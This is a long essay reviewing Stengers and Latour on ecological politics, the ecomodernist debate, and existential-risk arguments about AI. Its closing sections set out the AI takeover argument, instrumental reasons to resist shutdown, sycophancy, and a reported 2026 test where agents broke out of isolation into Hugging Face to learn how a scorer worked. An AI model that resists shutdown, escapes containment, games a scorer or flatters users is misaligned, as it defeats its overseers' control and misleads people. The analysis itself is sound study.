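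Stengers thinks the citizens' juries that considered the crops asked good questions, as did people whom sociologists had brought together for a study of public opinion. They wanted to know who would profit from crops whose risks everybody had to accept. They also asked how many researchers would do the promised monitoring, who would pay them and for how many years, and what would happen if something went wrong. Stengers draws practical conditions from these questions. The company should pay for the monitoring but not organise it, and growers should start small and go slowly enough to turn back.

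People can ask this without a degree in genetics. The commission had assessed the plant, and the citizens were also assessing the company and a monitoring service that didn't yet exist. Even if they had known the exact chance that rapeseed would pass on its genes, they wouldn't have known whether anyone would still be checking the fields in fifteen years.

Stengers joined the dispute over genetically modified crops because she was annoyed by the arrogance of scientists who claimed to have the answer to world hunger. She learned that the experts relied on thin reports prepared by the industry, and that companies answered most requests for more information by citing industrial secrecy. Critics accused activists who tore up trial fields of stopping research into the crops' effects on the countryside, but she says most of those fields were routine trials to get seed approved for sale. She also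 learned that biologists thought it obvious that crops containing their own insecticide would help resistant insects to appear, and that companies were using patents to gain control over both farming and research. Later, weeds that could survive Monsanto's herbicide Roundup spread, and farmers needed more than ten or twenty times the usual dose, which also made money for Monsanto.

Stengers writes as a participant, and her account is one-sided. She doesn't say whether the crops raised yields or reduced spraying, which a good jury would also have wanted to know. She writes as if GM crops had driven Indian smallholders to ruin and suicide, a link that other researchers dispute. But the critics were right about resistance, which is now a familiar problem for farmers who grow these crops.

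Stengers doesn't claim a victory, since GM crops spread across the Americas and Asia. She values how farmers, activists, scientists and ordinary citizens learned from one another and made officials stammer. Officials learned too and took up citizen conferences, but she says most of these steer participants into commenting on a solution and away from the question.

Stengers explains why a real jury does better. It runs its own inquiry and makes experts who seldom talk to each other answer questions in the same room. It doesn't begin with a course in genetics, which would turn its members back into schoolchildren. Its members are chosen by lot, so they have no reputation for expertise to protect. Her explanation is plausible but hard to test, because she says that juries work when their organisers don't rig the procedure, and a supporter could always decide afterwards that a disappointing jury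 had been rigged.

### Paying attention

The French phrase *faire attention* means both "to pay attention" and "to look out". Stengers calls it an art because people have to learn and practise it. It involves looking for connections between things usually kept apart, as the GM critics did with weeds, patents and research budgets, and not deciding too early what can be left out. She thinks those who put growth first demand the opposite, treating damage as necessary for progress and promising that later growth will make up for it.

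The precautionary principle ought to help. It allows authorities to act on a serious or irreversible risk to health or the environment before scientists have proved that the risk is real. The principle outraged some industrialists and scientists. Stengers replies that people teach children the same thing. She thinks the principle is too weak, because it covers only health and the environment and not, for example, the ruin of farmers.

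The measures must also be "proportionate". In practice, Stengers says, officials weigh the danger against the seller's losses, though the word could have meant weighing it against the product's benefit to the public. So when insects look likely to become resistant, officials write rules that make farmers' work harder and hope the farmers follow them, instead of banning the crop. The company never has to show that its product is worth having, because that is left to the market.

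Stengers explains well why "it's not proven" is such a poor answer to a worry. A laboratory proof is a rare success, in which someone has arranged an experiment so that the result supports one interpretation and stands up to objections. Outside the laboratory, where nobody has managed this, a lack of proof shows very little, yet experts treat it as a reason to disregard a danger. Bostrom doesn't wait for proof either, but he relies on estimates of how likely and how bad a disaster would be, while Stengers turns to an inquiry.

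The chapter "It Could Be Dangerous!" comes closer to a general theory of danger. Its title is what officials say when citizens organise and meddle in matters that are supposedly not their business. Stengers answers with the Greek word *pharmakon*, a drug that can cure or poison depending on the dose and how people use it. On this view, nobody can establish once and for all that something is safe, and certifying it as safe can make it more dangerous because people stop watching it.

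Stengers compares computer programmers with scientists. Programmers knew early on that their work might serve Big Brother, and some of them wrote licences that stop anyone from making shared software private. Scientists, she says, liked to think of their knowledge as innocent, and asked whether anyone blames the inventor of the axe for a murder. She thinks the programmers differed because they had never been promised that their work could help without also doing harm, not because they were better people.

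In Stengers's view, anyone who says "that could be dangerous" is already involved. They can either sit in judgement or ask how to help avoid the danger.

Monsanto could have said this to its critics. If the right response to a danger is to help get the dose right, then the critics should have helped Monsanto. Stengers could reply that the company wouldn't let questions about consequences put its product at risk, while the groups she defends have every reason to welcome such questions. This is a good reason to distrust the company, but it doesn't tell anyone how much danger is too much. People also have to survive their mistakes to learn the right dose, and nobody survives the disasters that Bostrom had in mind. The citizens' condition of going slowly enough to turn back helps only where turning back is possible.

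### Geoengineering and the infernal alternative

In *Capitalist Sorcery*, Stengers and Philippe Pignarre describe "infernal alternatives", in which people are told that refusing something bad will bring something worse. For example, workers ask for a pay rise, and their employer answers that the business will move abroad. The business may really leave, but Pignarre and Stengers want people to notice that somebody made the threat possible, through many small reorganisations that weakened those who might have resisted.

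Supporters of GM crops tried such a threat when they warned that a country that refused the crops would lose its scientists. Stengers thinks the threat failed because they improvised it too late, when nobody had yet arranged things to make it convincing.

She expects a far better one from geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, for instance by spreading particles that reflect sunlight. In her account, the oil interests and their allies first deny that the climate is warming. When denial stops working, others declare that cutting emissions is impossible and that geoengineering is the only solution left. The oil companies can then keep extracting while the public pays for geoengineering and private firms profit from it.

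Stengers thinks success in the war against warming would be the worst outcome in one respect, because the war would then never stop. The rescuers would hold humanity hostage, since they could always say "either it's us, your saviors, or it's the end of the world".

Stengers is right about the reflecting particles, though she doesn't give the physical reason. They cool the planet but leave the carbon dioxide in the air, and they fall out of the sky within a year or two, so they have to be continually replaced. If the replacement suddenly stopped, much of the warming they had masked would arrive within a decade or so. Her argument is much weaker against schemes that remove carbon dioxide from the air, because stopping them wouldn't cause such a rebound.

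Stengers is also suspicious of the word "Anthropocene". She expects people to call on Man to save the planet he has altered, with technology they will describe as regrettably necessary. People who talk like this lose sight of which humans altered the planet and which would be in control. She grants that many of them mean well. She remarks that the rival word "capitalocene" will name an extremely short epoch if capitalism keeps its hold. Her account is guesswork as an explanation of why "Anthropocene" caught on. Latour used the word too, and he thought that taking control of the planet was a form of madness.

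A harder problem is that people sometimes do have only bad options. If emissions stay high for another thirty years, refusing geoengineering might kill more people than using it, and knowing who caused the situation wouldn't give anyone a third option. Stengers herself says that time is running out for fairly clear measures. Her idea is most useful early on, while people can still stop somebody from closing off the alternatives.

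### Science, capitalism and the missing programme

Stengers expects the self-appointed defenders of reason to accuse her of hostility to science. She answers that climate scientists did their work and raised the alarm under heavy pressure, and she wants to protect them from also being asked to decide what everyone must do. She criticizes what she calls Science with a capital S, the authority people invoke to end an argument. She calls herself a daughter of the Enlightenment and is tired of academics who dismiss everything as "just a social construction". She also praises the geneticist Christian Vélot, who risked his research grants to say publicly what his colleagues wouldn't.

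This is convincing, but her treatment of Anton Mesmer is less so. In 1784 a royal commission that included Lavoisier and Benjamin Franklin tested the Viennese physician's claim that he cured people with a magnetic fluid. Subjects reacted when they wrongly believed someone was magnetising them, but not when someone magnetised them without their knowledge. The commissioners concluded that imagination produced the effects.

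Stengers objects that the commissioners who investigated Mesmer had set out to discredit him and never studied his cures. One of them, the naturalist Jussieu, had wanted a careful study of traditional healing by touch, and it is a pity that nobody took up his proposal. But Mesmer had claimed that a fluid was at work, and the commissioners found a clever way to test that claim. A citizens' jury might have asked for the same test.

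Stengers holds capitalism responsible for provoking Gaia. She describes it as a machine, not a collection of greedy people, so she sees no point in appealing to executives' consciences. But she warns her allies not to add the climate to capitalism's list of crimes and then carry on as before. She also blames the state and the old socialist dream of conquering nature. This partly answers the objection that the Soviet Union burned plenty of coal and ruined the Aral Sea without capitalism. If that dream can do such harm by itself, though, capitalism is only part of the explanation, and she doesn't say how large a part.

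Stengers admits that she has no programme, and tells readers not to expect an answer to "What is to be done?" In the book, she reasons that a plan from people like her would once again give the first and last word to those who caused the trouble. She even fears the word "degrowth", because of its "threatening arithmetic rationality". In *Relearning The Art of Paying Attention*, Savransky and Stengers discuss her habit of making concepts that provoke thought without telling others what to do.

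The book contains something close to a method in its account of American activists who practise non-violent direct action, whom Stengers admires. Before an action, they assume that the police will try to provoke them and that the authorities will use prosecutions and fines to turn them against each other. So they talk about what each can bear, and nobody has to pretend to be as brave as the rest. They prepare for betrayal without estimating how likely it is.

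In a 2025 article in *Science, Technology & Human Values*, Martin Savransky traces how Stengers's thought has changed over the past decade or so. She had earlier hoped for a kind of diplomacy, in which scientists and their critics could explain what mattered to them without disparaging one another. Savransky argues that this hope is now in trouble because capitalism is destroying the communities that would have sent the diplomats. He finds her later hope in "interstices", the cracks in the present order where people learn to pose their own questions.

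One of his examples comes from the anthropologist Marisol de la Cadena. A mining project in the Peruvian Andes required draining a lagoon, and the company promised reservoirs that would serve the local population several times over. People refused because for them the lagoon was more than a quantity of water.

Savransky insists that no interstice can be scaled up and that none can teach everybody else what to do. That may work for a lagoon, but carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, and warming depends on total emissions. Stengers grants that no local success will be enough and that people still need open political struggle. She also has reason to distrust limits, since governments would negotiate them and the poor would bear most of the burden. But she cites climate models and satellites, alongside what the Inuit know, as evidence that people have gone beyond what Gaia will tolerate.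 Somebody will have to add up the world's emissions to find out whether the local responses are working.

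## The ecomodernists and their critics

Stengers expected people to say that Man had to rescue the planet he had altered, using technology they would call regrettably necessary. In April 2015 eighteen scientists, writers and campaigners published *An Ecomodernist Manifesto*, which made a similar case but without the regret. Asafu-Adjaye, Blomqvist and colleagues (2015) argued that people who used knowledge and technology wisely could have "a good, or even great, Anthropocene". The signatories included Stewart Brand, founder of the *Whole Earth Catalog*; the environmental scientist Erle Ellis; the physicist David Keith, who works on capturing carbon dioxide from the air; and Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, founders of the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank.

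Ecomodernists share the long-standing environmental aim of leaving more room for other species, but they reject the hope of living in harmony with nature because they think people damage whatever they depend on. People who cook with electricity instead of charcoal, for example, don't need to cut down forests for fuel. *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* states that "Nature unused is nature spared." Latour, by contrast, thinks people become more entangled with the natural world every year.

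### Decoupling

The signatories call this separation decoupling and distinguish two degrees of it. In relative decoupling, environmental damage grows more slowly than the economy. In absolute decoupling, total damage falls while the economy grows. If an economy grows by 3 per cent a year and each unit of output does 2 per cent less damage every year, total damage still rises by about 1 per cent a year. Total damage falls only when damage per unit of output falls faster than output grows.

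The ecomodernists argue that higher yields let farmers grow the same food on less land, so they abandon the worst fields and the trees come back. Forest covered about half of New England at the end of the nineteenth century and covers about 80 per cent of it now. Productive farms also need fewer workers. Roughly half the US population worked the land in 1880, and less than 2 per cent does today. The others moved to cities, which take up between 1 and 3 per cent of the Earth's surface and where people have fewer children. All this takes a great deal of energy, for fertiliser, tractors, recycling metal and desalinating seawater, so the plan depends on cheap, clean energy. The ecomodernists favour nuclear power and better solar cells, and doubt that most other renewables could supply enough without covering too much land.

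*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* says that the land needed to grow crops and animal feed for the average person halved in the fifty years from the mid-1960s. World population more than doubled over the same period, so the total land needed did not fall, which makes this relative decoupling. It is still an achievement, because otherwise farmers would have ploughed up an enormous amount of forest and grassland.

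*An Ecomodernist Manifesto* acknowledges that energy production and carbon dioxide in the air have risen together for three centuries, and that countries aren't cutting emissions fast enough to keep warming below 2 degrees. Its signatories expect energy use to keep rising for most of this century because poor people need more of it. They say a new coal-fired power station in Bangladesh will pollute the air but also save lives, and they predict that development will win wherever it conflicts with climate policy.

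I think this is the best argument in the manifesto.

If the signatories are right, consuming less can't solve the problem alone. Halving everyone's consumption would at best halve emissions, and warming continues until net emissions are close to zero. Someone has to build clean energy that countries such as Bangladesh can afford. The signatories ask for public research, subsidies and regulation to support new technology, and they say that technological progress isn't inevitable. Critics often overlook this and take ecomodernists for believers in the free market.

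More than ten years later, the record on decoupling is mixed. Over twenty countries, including Britain, have cut their carbon dioxide emissions while their economies grew, and moving factories abroad explains only part of the decline. But global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are higher than in 2015. The UN's International Resource Panel estimates that people extract over 100 billion tonnes of materials a year, more than three times as much as in 1970. The world economy grew faster than material extraction over that period, so this is also relative decoupling.

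The ecomodernists have been closer to right about land. Total farmland has shrunk slightly since about 2000, as they would have predicted. Most of the decline is in pasture, though, and researchers using satellite maps found that cropland grew by about 9 per cent between 2003 and 2019. Roughly half of the new fields replaced natural vegetation. Higher yields can speed up clearing by making each new field more profitable, so higher yields spare land only if governments protect forests. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper since 2015, which supports the ecomodernists' belief in invention, although they had expected more from nuclear reactors.

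### Latour and the Breakthrough Institute

Latour had been reading Nordhaus and Shellenberger since 2007, and at first he liked their work. *Post-environmentalism* (Kallis and Bliss 2019) traces their ideas to their years working for environmental campaigns in California and then as pollsters and consultants. Nordhaus told Kallis and Bliss that most of his environmentalist colleagues had seemed out of touch with other Americans, and that every head of an environmental group should have to spend a week knocking on suburban doors. In a 2004 essay, *The Death of Environmentalism*, he and Shellenberger argued that legal limits had worked against water pollution but couldn't work against carbon, because limiting carbon in an economy that runs on fossil fuels would limit the whole economy. Their polls showed that Americans cared most about jobs, so they proposed talking about growth and public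 investment instead. They expanded the argument into a book, *Break Through* (2007).

In *"It's development, stupid!" or How to Modernize Modernization?*, his 2007 review of the book, Latour agrees that talk of limits has paralysed green politics but calls the book unfair to environmentalists. He especially enjoys a thought experiment in which the authors rewrite a Churchill speech on uniting Europe and a Tony Blair speech on global warming, each in the style of the other. Europe stays in ruins after Churchill speaks like Blair, but people act on the climate after Blair speaks like Churchill.

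Latour adds that although the Moderns tell a story in which science and technology free people from nature, in practice people have attached themselves to more and more things, from soil bacteria to satellites. Even a nature reserve needs constant work to keep it looking natural. When the consequences of these attachments come back as a changing climate, many environmentalists are horrified and want to withdraw.

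Latour compares them to Mary Shelley's Dr Frankenstein, who repents of having made a monster. Latour thinks Frankenstein's real crime was abandoning the creature, which tells him that it was good at first and became a criminal only after he ran away from it. Latour argues that people who make technologies should stay with them and deal with what they do, as parents do with children. He similarly reads the precautionary principle as a rule that makes people answerable for the unexpected consequences of what they do.

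The Breakthrough Institute published a shortened version of Latour's review as *Love Your Monsters* (Latour, 2012). The short version omits his complaints that "the politics of possibility" was a boring slogan and that Nordhaus and Shellenberger still offered too narrow a range of options. The institute's *The Monsters of Bruno Latour* states that the essay has significant implications for genetically modified crops and next-generation nuclear power, but Latour recommends neither in it.

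Clive Hamilton, an Australian writer on public ethics, thought Latour had blamed the wrong man. His *Love Your Scapegoats* rewrites the plot of *Frankenstein* so that the true creator is Frankenstein's chemistry professor, who never runs away and takes great pride in the monster. This is a good reply, because the companies that sell coal and oil have always loved their products.

Latour was speaking very differently by June 2015, when the Breakthrough Institute invited him to address its annual conference in Sausalito, near San Francisco. In the talk, which became *Fifty Shades of Green* (Latour, 2015), he said he wasn't sure anyone had fully understood "love your monsters", and that ecomodernism was a monster he might not learn to love. He compared it to the electronic cigarette, which lets a chain smoker behave just as before, with the happy support of his doctor and his mother.

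His main charge was that the signatories wrote as if humans were still the only actors, deciding how much space and money to give to Mother Nature. He mentioned *Life of Pi*, whose hero would love to be in a different boat from the tiger. The signatories do acknowledge the danger, writing that climate change, ozone loss and ocean acidification could have catastrophic effects on societies. But they treat these threats as a reason to develop better energy systems and don't consider what would happen if the Earth reacted faster than people could build them.

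Latour also asked the ecomodernists for a detailed list of their friends and enemies, because he thought they had no politics without one. The Breakthrough Institute's *What is Modern in Ecomodernism?* records the panel's replies. Matthew Nisbet of Northeastern University said that the manifesto was a platform for new ideas and that a movement needn't start by dividing people up. The sociologist Steve Fuller agreed with Latour that modernity is a myth, but thought it a useful one, which people tell themselves for motivation and to check whether they are doing things right. Ellis, the only signatory among the three, said he had learned that there was no such thing as the Anthropocene, only "Anthropocenes". Latour liked the idea of bringing people together to disagree, but asked, "What do you do with the disagreement?" Nobody on the panel seems to have answered him. Latour overlooked, however,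 that the signatories do criticise particular opponents, such as the governments of Germany, Japan and California, for closing nuclear power plants.

### Providence, amnesia and degrowth

*Environmental Humanities* published five replies to the manifesto, including Latour's talk and one by Hamilton. The Breakthrough Institute listed all five on its site in *Replies to "An Ecomodernist Manifesto"*. Hamilton had already attacked the idea in *The New Environmentalism Will Lead Us To Disaster* (Hamilton, 2014), and his paper at Sausalito criticized its structure.

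A theodicy is an argument that evil is compatible with a good God because it serves some larger purpose. Hamilton (2015), in *The Theodicy of the "Good Anthropocene"*, says that ecomodernists have put human progress in God's place, so that a ruined climate becomes a stage on the way to universal prosperity. He thinks this implies that the suffering of drought and flood victims is justified. The signatories don't say this, and since they write that progress isn't inevitable, they can't be relying on providence. Still, Hamilton is right that they seldom mention who will be hurt before the good Anthropocene arrives.

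Hamilton's scientific objection is better. Ellis wrote in 2011 that people had transformed nature and the Earth had only become more productive, with "little evidence to date that this dynamic has been fundamentally altered". Hamilton replies that the Anthropocene is the name for exactly that alteration. Forests and fields recovered from human damage under the stable climate of the Holocene, and nobody can assume that they will recover under a different one. This argument holds whether or not geologists recognise the Anthropocene as an epoch. But he goes too far in saying that by 2100 the Earth will very likely be hotter than it has been for 15 million years. Current policies would lead to about 3 degrees of warming, and the Earth was about that warm some three million years ago.

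In *The Moderns' Amnesia in Two Registers*, the geographers Collard, Dempsey and Sundberg (2015) accuse *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* of forgetting both the violence of modernisation and the struggles behind its benefits. The manifesto credits modernisation with freeing women from the status of property, but Collard and colleagues answer that women and their allies won that freedom in hard battles. They also argue that the word "humanity" hides the fact that some people get most of the benefits while others suffer most of the damage. They cite a calculation by the climate scientist Damon Matthews that the United States owes the world $4 trillion for its carbon emissions since 1990.

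The critics' most interesting example is New England. They say that its forests could return because colonists had removed the Native Americans, but this leaves out a step. The colonists first cleared much of the land themselves, and the trees came back when farming declined there and expanded further west. The western farms also stood on land taken from Native Americans, so the regrowth still depended on dispossession. The objection applies to decoupling in general, because a forest may regrow in one place while somebody clears land elsewhere to grow the food. The signatories could fairly answer that the gains have spread too. They cite a rise in average life expectancy from 30 to 70 years, which couldn't have happened if only the rich had benefited.

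In *An Ecomodernist Mishmash*, Giorgos Kallis, an environmental scientist in Barcelona, argues that the manifesto is incoherent. The manifesto says the whole planet is now human and then promises to "re-wild" it. It also calls for people to have less material contact with nature and a deeper emotional connection to it, and Kallis asks whether they will get this from "Tarzan video games". He also asks Latour who will take responsibility after a nuclear accident, and how, if people should care for their Frankensteins.

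Kallis wants degrowth, a deliberate reduction in the size of the economy. He thinks a society should choose limits because life would be simpler and people would have closer ties with one another and with other creatures, not because nature forces limits on them. He also denies Latour's claim that limits cut people off from the world, since walking along a river can attach someone to it as much as damming it can. This is a stronger position than the one Nordhaus and Shellenberger usually attack. But he misdescribes the manifesto as favoring nuclear power and not solar, when it names advanced solar among the most plausible long-term energy sources. He also doubts that nuclear power is clean once mining and waste are included, but most studies that include them find emissions about as low as those of wind.

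An ecomodernist speaking for the Breakthrough Institute replies to talk of limits that "a closed earth system implies a closed human future" (reprinted in Genetic Literacy Project, *Why the entrenched environmental movement is incapable of solving the climate change crisis*, 2024). This doesn't answer Kallis, who would be happy with a steady economy. The passage about Bangladesh is a stronger objection to his view. He could say that only rich countries' economies need to shrink, but then he would have to persuade those countries' voters, and poor countries would still need clean power.

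### The doomsday mood

On the first night at Sausalito, Latour heard a woman exclaim, "Let's move away from that doomsday mood." He answered in his talk that catastrophism had passed from poets and playwrights to the Earth itself, and wasn't an ideology people had imposed on a calm planet. He found it absurd that people were meanwhile telling one another to keep quiet. He counted the woman's side among the Moderns who think they already live after the end.

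Ecomodernists argue that predicting doom doesn't move people to act, and some also argue that the predictions aren't justified. Nordhaus started with the first complaint. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Why I Stopped Being A Climate Catastrophist*, he returns to a passage in *Break Through* in which he and Shellenberger predicted that fifty more years of burning coal and oil at the same rate would raise the seas, destroy the Amazon and set off wars over basic resources. When he wrote that, he believed in the catastrophe and wanted a more cheerful way to talk about preventing it. He later came to doubt that the catastrophe was coming.

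The signatories disagree with one another. In 2020, Shellenberger published *Apocalypse Never* and another signatory, Mark Lynas, published *Our Final Warning*, which describes what each degree of warming up to six would do. Lynas has since written a book about nuclear war.

In 2007 Latour shared the ecomodernists' complaint that gloom paralyses people, but by 2015 he thought people weren't frightened enough. Each view could be true of different people, and neither he nor the ecomodernists offer much evidence beyond polls and speeches. Neither side argues from the odds of human extinction. The ecomodernists call the dangers "difficult to quantify", and Latour doesn't try to quantify them. His reply works against someone who thinks alarm is only a mood, because droughts and storms don't depend on anybody's mood, but it doesn't help anyone decide how alarmed to be.

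### Ecomodernists on AI

The signatories have said very little about alarm over AI, though people who object to climate alarm might be expected to object to it in the same terms. One of them may have done so in passing, but the movement has no recognisable position. The Breakthrough Institute's *Ecomodernism* page lists articles up to the spring of 2026, on subjects such as Marx, Jane Goodall and the dire wolf, but no title mentions the dangers of AI.

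Writers who did not sign the manifesto have also compared fears about climate change with fears about AI. In *From the Ecomodernist* (Ball, 2026), the blogger Matt Ball introduces excerpts from an article in the Institute's magazine by mentioning climate doomers and AI doomers together, and remarks that doomers have always existed. He quotes a 1971 claim that a billion people who had worried about nuclear bombs since the war had died of other causes, and so had worried for nothing. This is a poor argument, because nobody would have been around to make it if the worriers had been right. In The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026), a columnist likens a new documentary about AI to Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* and says he is not convinced.

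Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, didn't sign *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), but he endorsed ecomodernism in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), where he also discussed AI. He thinks that people who fear a takeover by machines confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. He also finds it odd to imagine engineers clever enough to build an all-powerful system and foolish enough to hand it control without testing it. He takes climate change much more seriously, as a danger that people can deal with through carbon prices and nuclear power, but he dislikes fatalism about both. He wrote this before chatbots came into general use, and his point about engineers depends on companies being careful.

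Pinker's chapter on existential threats also contains a version of the ecomodernist complaint about gloom. He criticizes writers on technological risk for ignoring the effects of a "drumbeat of doom", and cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that they should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they loved. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* objects that the phrase "drumbeat of doom" is misleading. The survey doesn't show that warnings made these people selfish, since people who already distrust everyone else may be more likely to expect the worst.

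Some writing about AI has taken up Latour's monsters. Scientific American's *As Frankenstein Turns 200, Can We Control Our Modern Monsters?* contrasts his advice with the views of Elon Musk, who called AI "our greatest existential threat" and wants people to be able to escape to Mars if it goes wrong. On this reading, Musk is like Frankenstein, who fled his laboratory. Karaali's *Can ChatGPT be a lovable monster?* (2024) considers its title question through Latour's essay. Both take Latour's parable as general advice about living with AI. He doesn't mention one of its limits, which is that Shelley's creature is stronger and faster than Frankenstein from the start, while parents are stronger than their children for years.

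## Existential-risk studies and the case about AI

An AI system might become more powerful than the people who made it. Many existential-risk researchers rank this danger above nuclear war and climate change. They think a permanent disaster is far worse than one people can recover from, and that AI is one of the few things that could cause a permanent one.

### What counts as an existential risk

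In 2002 Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and by whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while death is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. He classed the thinning of the ozone layer as global and endurable. He used the term existential risks for those that are both global and terminal, and defined them as risks of an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

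The second half of that definition covers disasters that need not kill anyone. Bostrom would count it as an existential disaster if people never outgrew their present biology, whereas he would consider a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years "extremely horrible" but endurable. Most people would find this ranking strange, and it depends on his hopes for a posthuman future.

Bostrom reworded the definition of existential risk in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). An existential risk threatened either the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the lasting loss of most of its potential for "desirable future development". "Premature" excludes a species that dies out after a very long and full history. "Desirable" requires somebody to judge which futures are good, and Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp have criticised Bostrom for judging by transhumanist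 ideals. Under this definition, human extinction might not count if machines that people had built carried on a good civilisation.

In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly, as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He excludes "new dark ages for humanity or the natural world", though they would be terrible. This leaves out much of what Latour and Stengers wrote about, unless the damage could never be undone. According to Beard and Torres, Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed another definition in 2015, which covers any event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, including a world dictatorship that lasted for ages and then fell.

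Bostrom also had an economic reason for treating these risks separately. Reducing one protects everybody, including people who contributed nothing, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. Future generations would benefit too, but they can't contribute.

### How small chances become large numbers

In the 2013 paper Bostrom supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years, with a billion people alive at any time and each living for a century. That gives 10⁷ centuries × 10⁹ people = 10¹⁶ future lives. On these assumptions, cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save a hundred million lives in expectation, which is a hundred times as valuable as saving a million people.

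The first number assumes that humanity also survives every later danger. If each century instead carries a one-in-ten chance of extinction, humanity could expect to last about nine more centuries after this one, or 9 × 10⁹ future lives, and the same cut in this century's risk is worth about 90 lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has pressed this objection in detail. Oddly, the calculation gives an enormous value only if the danger is high now and later falls almost to nothing. Ord believes roughly this. He expects that humanity will either make itself safe over the next few centuries or probably lose its future.

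The argument based on the 10¹⁶ figure also rests on the assumption that creating a happy person is as good as saving one. The philosopher Jan Narveson replied to utilitarians long ago that one can favour making people happy without caring whether more happy people exist.

Nobody could measure a change in risk as small as 10⁻⁸, or be sure of its direction. Paying for AI safety research might lower the risk by that much, or raise it by helping companies build stronger systems sooner. The huge number would multiply the harm as much as the benefit.

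Bostrom pushes the multiplication much further by imagining simulated minds that live 10⁵⁴ years between them, an estimate he gives a 1 per cent chance of being right. Beard and Torres report that he values cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give about 10³⁰ if each life lasts a century. His conclusion that tiny reductions in risk are enormously valuable survives this error by a factor of ten billion, which is a good reason to distrust the method. Critics compare it to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger promises to create an immense amount of happiness if you hand over your wallet. You think he is lying, but multiplying the tiny chance that he isn't by the promised happiness implies that you should pay.

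The best case for the field doesn't depend on these sums. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten. If there were even a one-in-a-hundred chance that AI would kill everyone, eliminating that risk would save about 80 million people alive today, in expectation, even without counting future people. That would be important under almost any moral theory. Whether there is good reason to think the chance is anywhere near that large depends on the argument about AI.

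### The argument about AI

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two ways in which AI might lead to extinction. One is accident or misuse, above all with biological and chemical weapons. Researchers have already turned a system for designing medicines into one that proposed thousands of possible chemical warfare agents. The other way, which gets more attention, is that a system pursues goals that conflict with human survival. That argument has four premises:

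1. People will build AI systems that surpass them at planning, persuasion, research and other skills that bring power.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from the ones their makers intended.
3. Whatever its goal, such a system will have reason to gain resources and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off or change it.
4. People will fail to keep control of it.

If all four are true, a system could take the future permanently out of human hands, and might kill everyone.

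### Capability and goals

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one, and that this would repeat until machines far surpassed people. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) objected that nobody had observed such an "intelligence explosion" in the sixty years since. As of November 2025, he wrote, progress had followed smooth curves and human researchers had supplied every major new design. He also thought returns were shrinking, since yearly research spending had grown from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6.

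The MMLU figures prove little because the best models were already close to the maximum score of 100. Harder tests show larger gains. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the longest task a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, a model from 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is about the most METR's tasks can measure.

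El Louadi's point about human researchers has held up better. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. AI systems clearly do more of this work than they did when El Louadi wrote, though people still judge it. The first premise doesn't need an intelligence explosion, since steady progress past the human level would be enough.

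In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord gave another reason for doubt. Language models learn from human writing, which quickly pulls them up to the human level but might leave them there. There is no sign of such a plateau in the scores since then, but they come from tasks that people can do, so they can't show whether models will plateau at a higher level.

King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Early writers on AI feared a similar problem, that nobody would manage to tell a machine enough about human values. Ord thinks language models have largely removed this difficulty, since developers have trained them on something like a trillion words, including most fiction and a great deal of ethics. He says the challenge now is to make the models care about those values.

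El Louadi thinks the models already defer to people too much. They flatter users and agree with them even when the users are wrong, which a cold machine with its own plans would be unlikely to do. But developers didn't intend this. They rewarded answers that people liked and got systems that seek approval at the expense of truth, which is a small example of the second premise.

A much larger incident occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (August 2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that they did so mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

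### Power and control

An AI system can't finish its task if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, whatever the task is. More money, computing power and knowledge would also help with most tasks. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence. A system can therefore find power useful without wishing to dominate, which is a reply to Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with such a wish.

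Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI won't necessarily seek power, because whether it gains anything from power depends on its objective, its abilities and the limits people set. A program that answers one question and stops, for example, has little use for money. In 2024, Ord had some hope of avoiding the problem because language models are not agents by nature. He thought developers might build very capable systems that only answer questions, and use those to make agents safe. Companies have since built agents anyway, because customers value an AI that carries out a long job more than one that describes how to do it.

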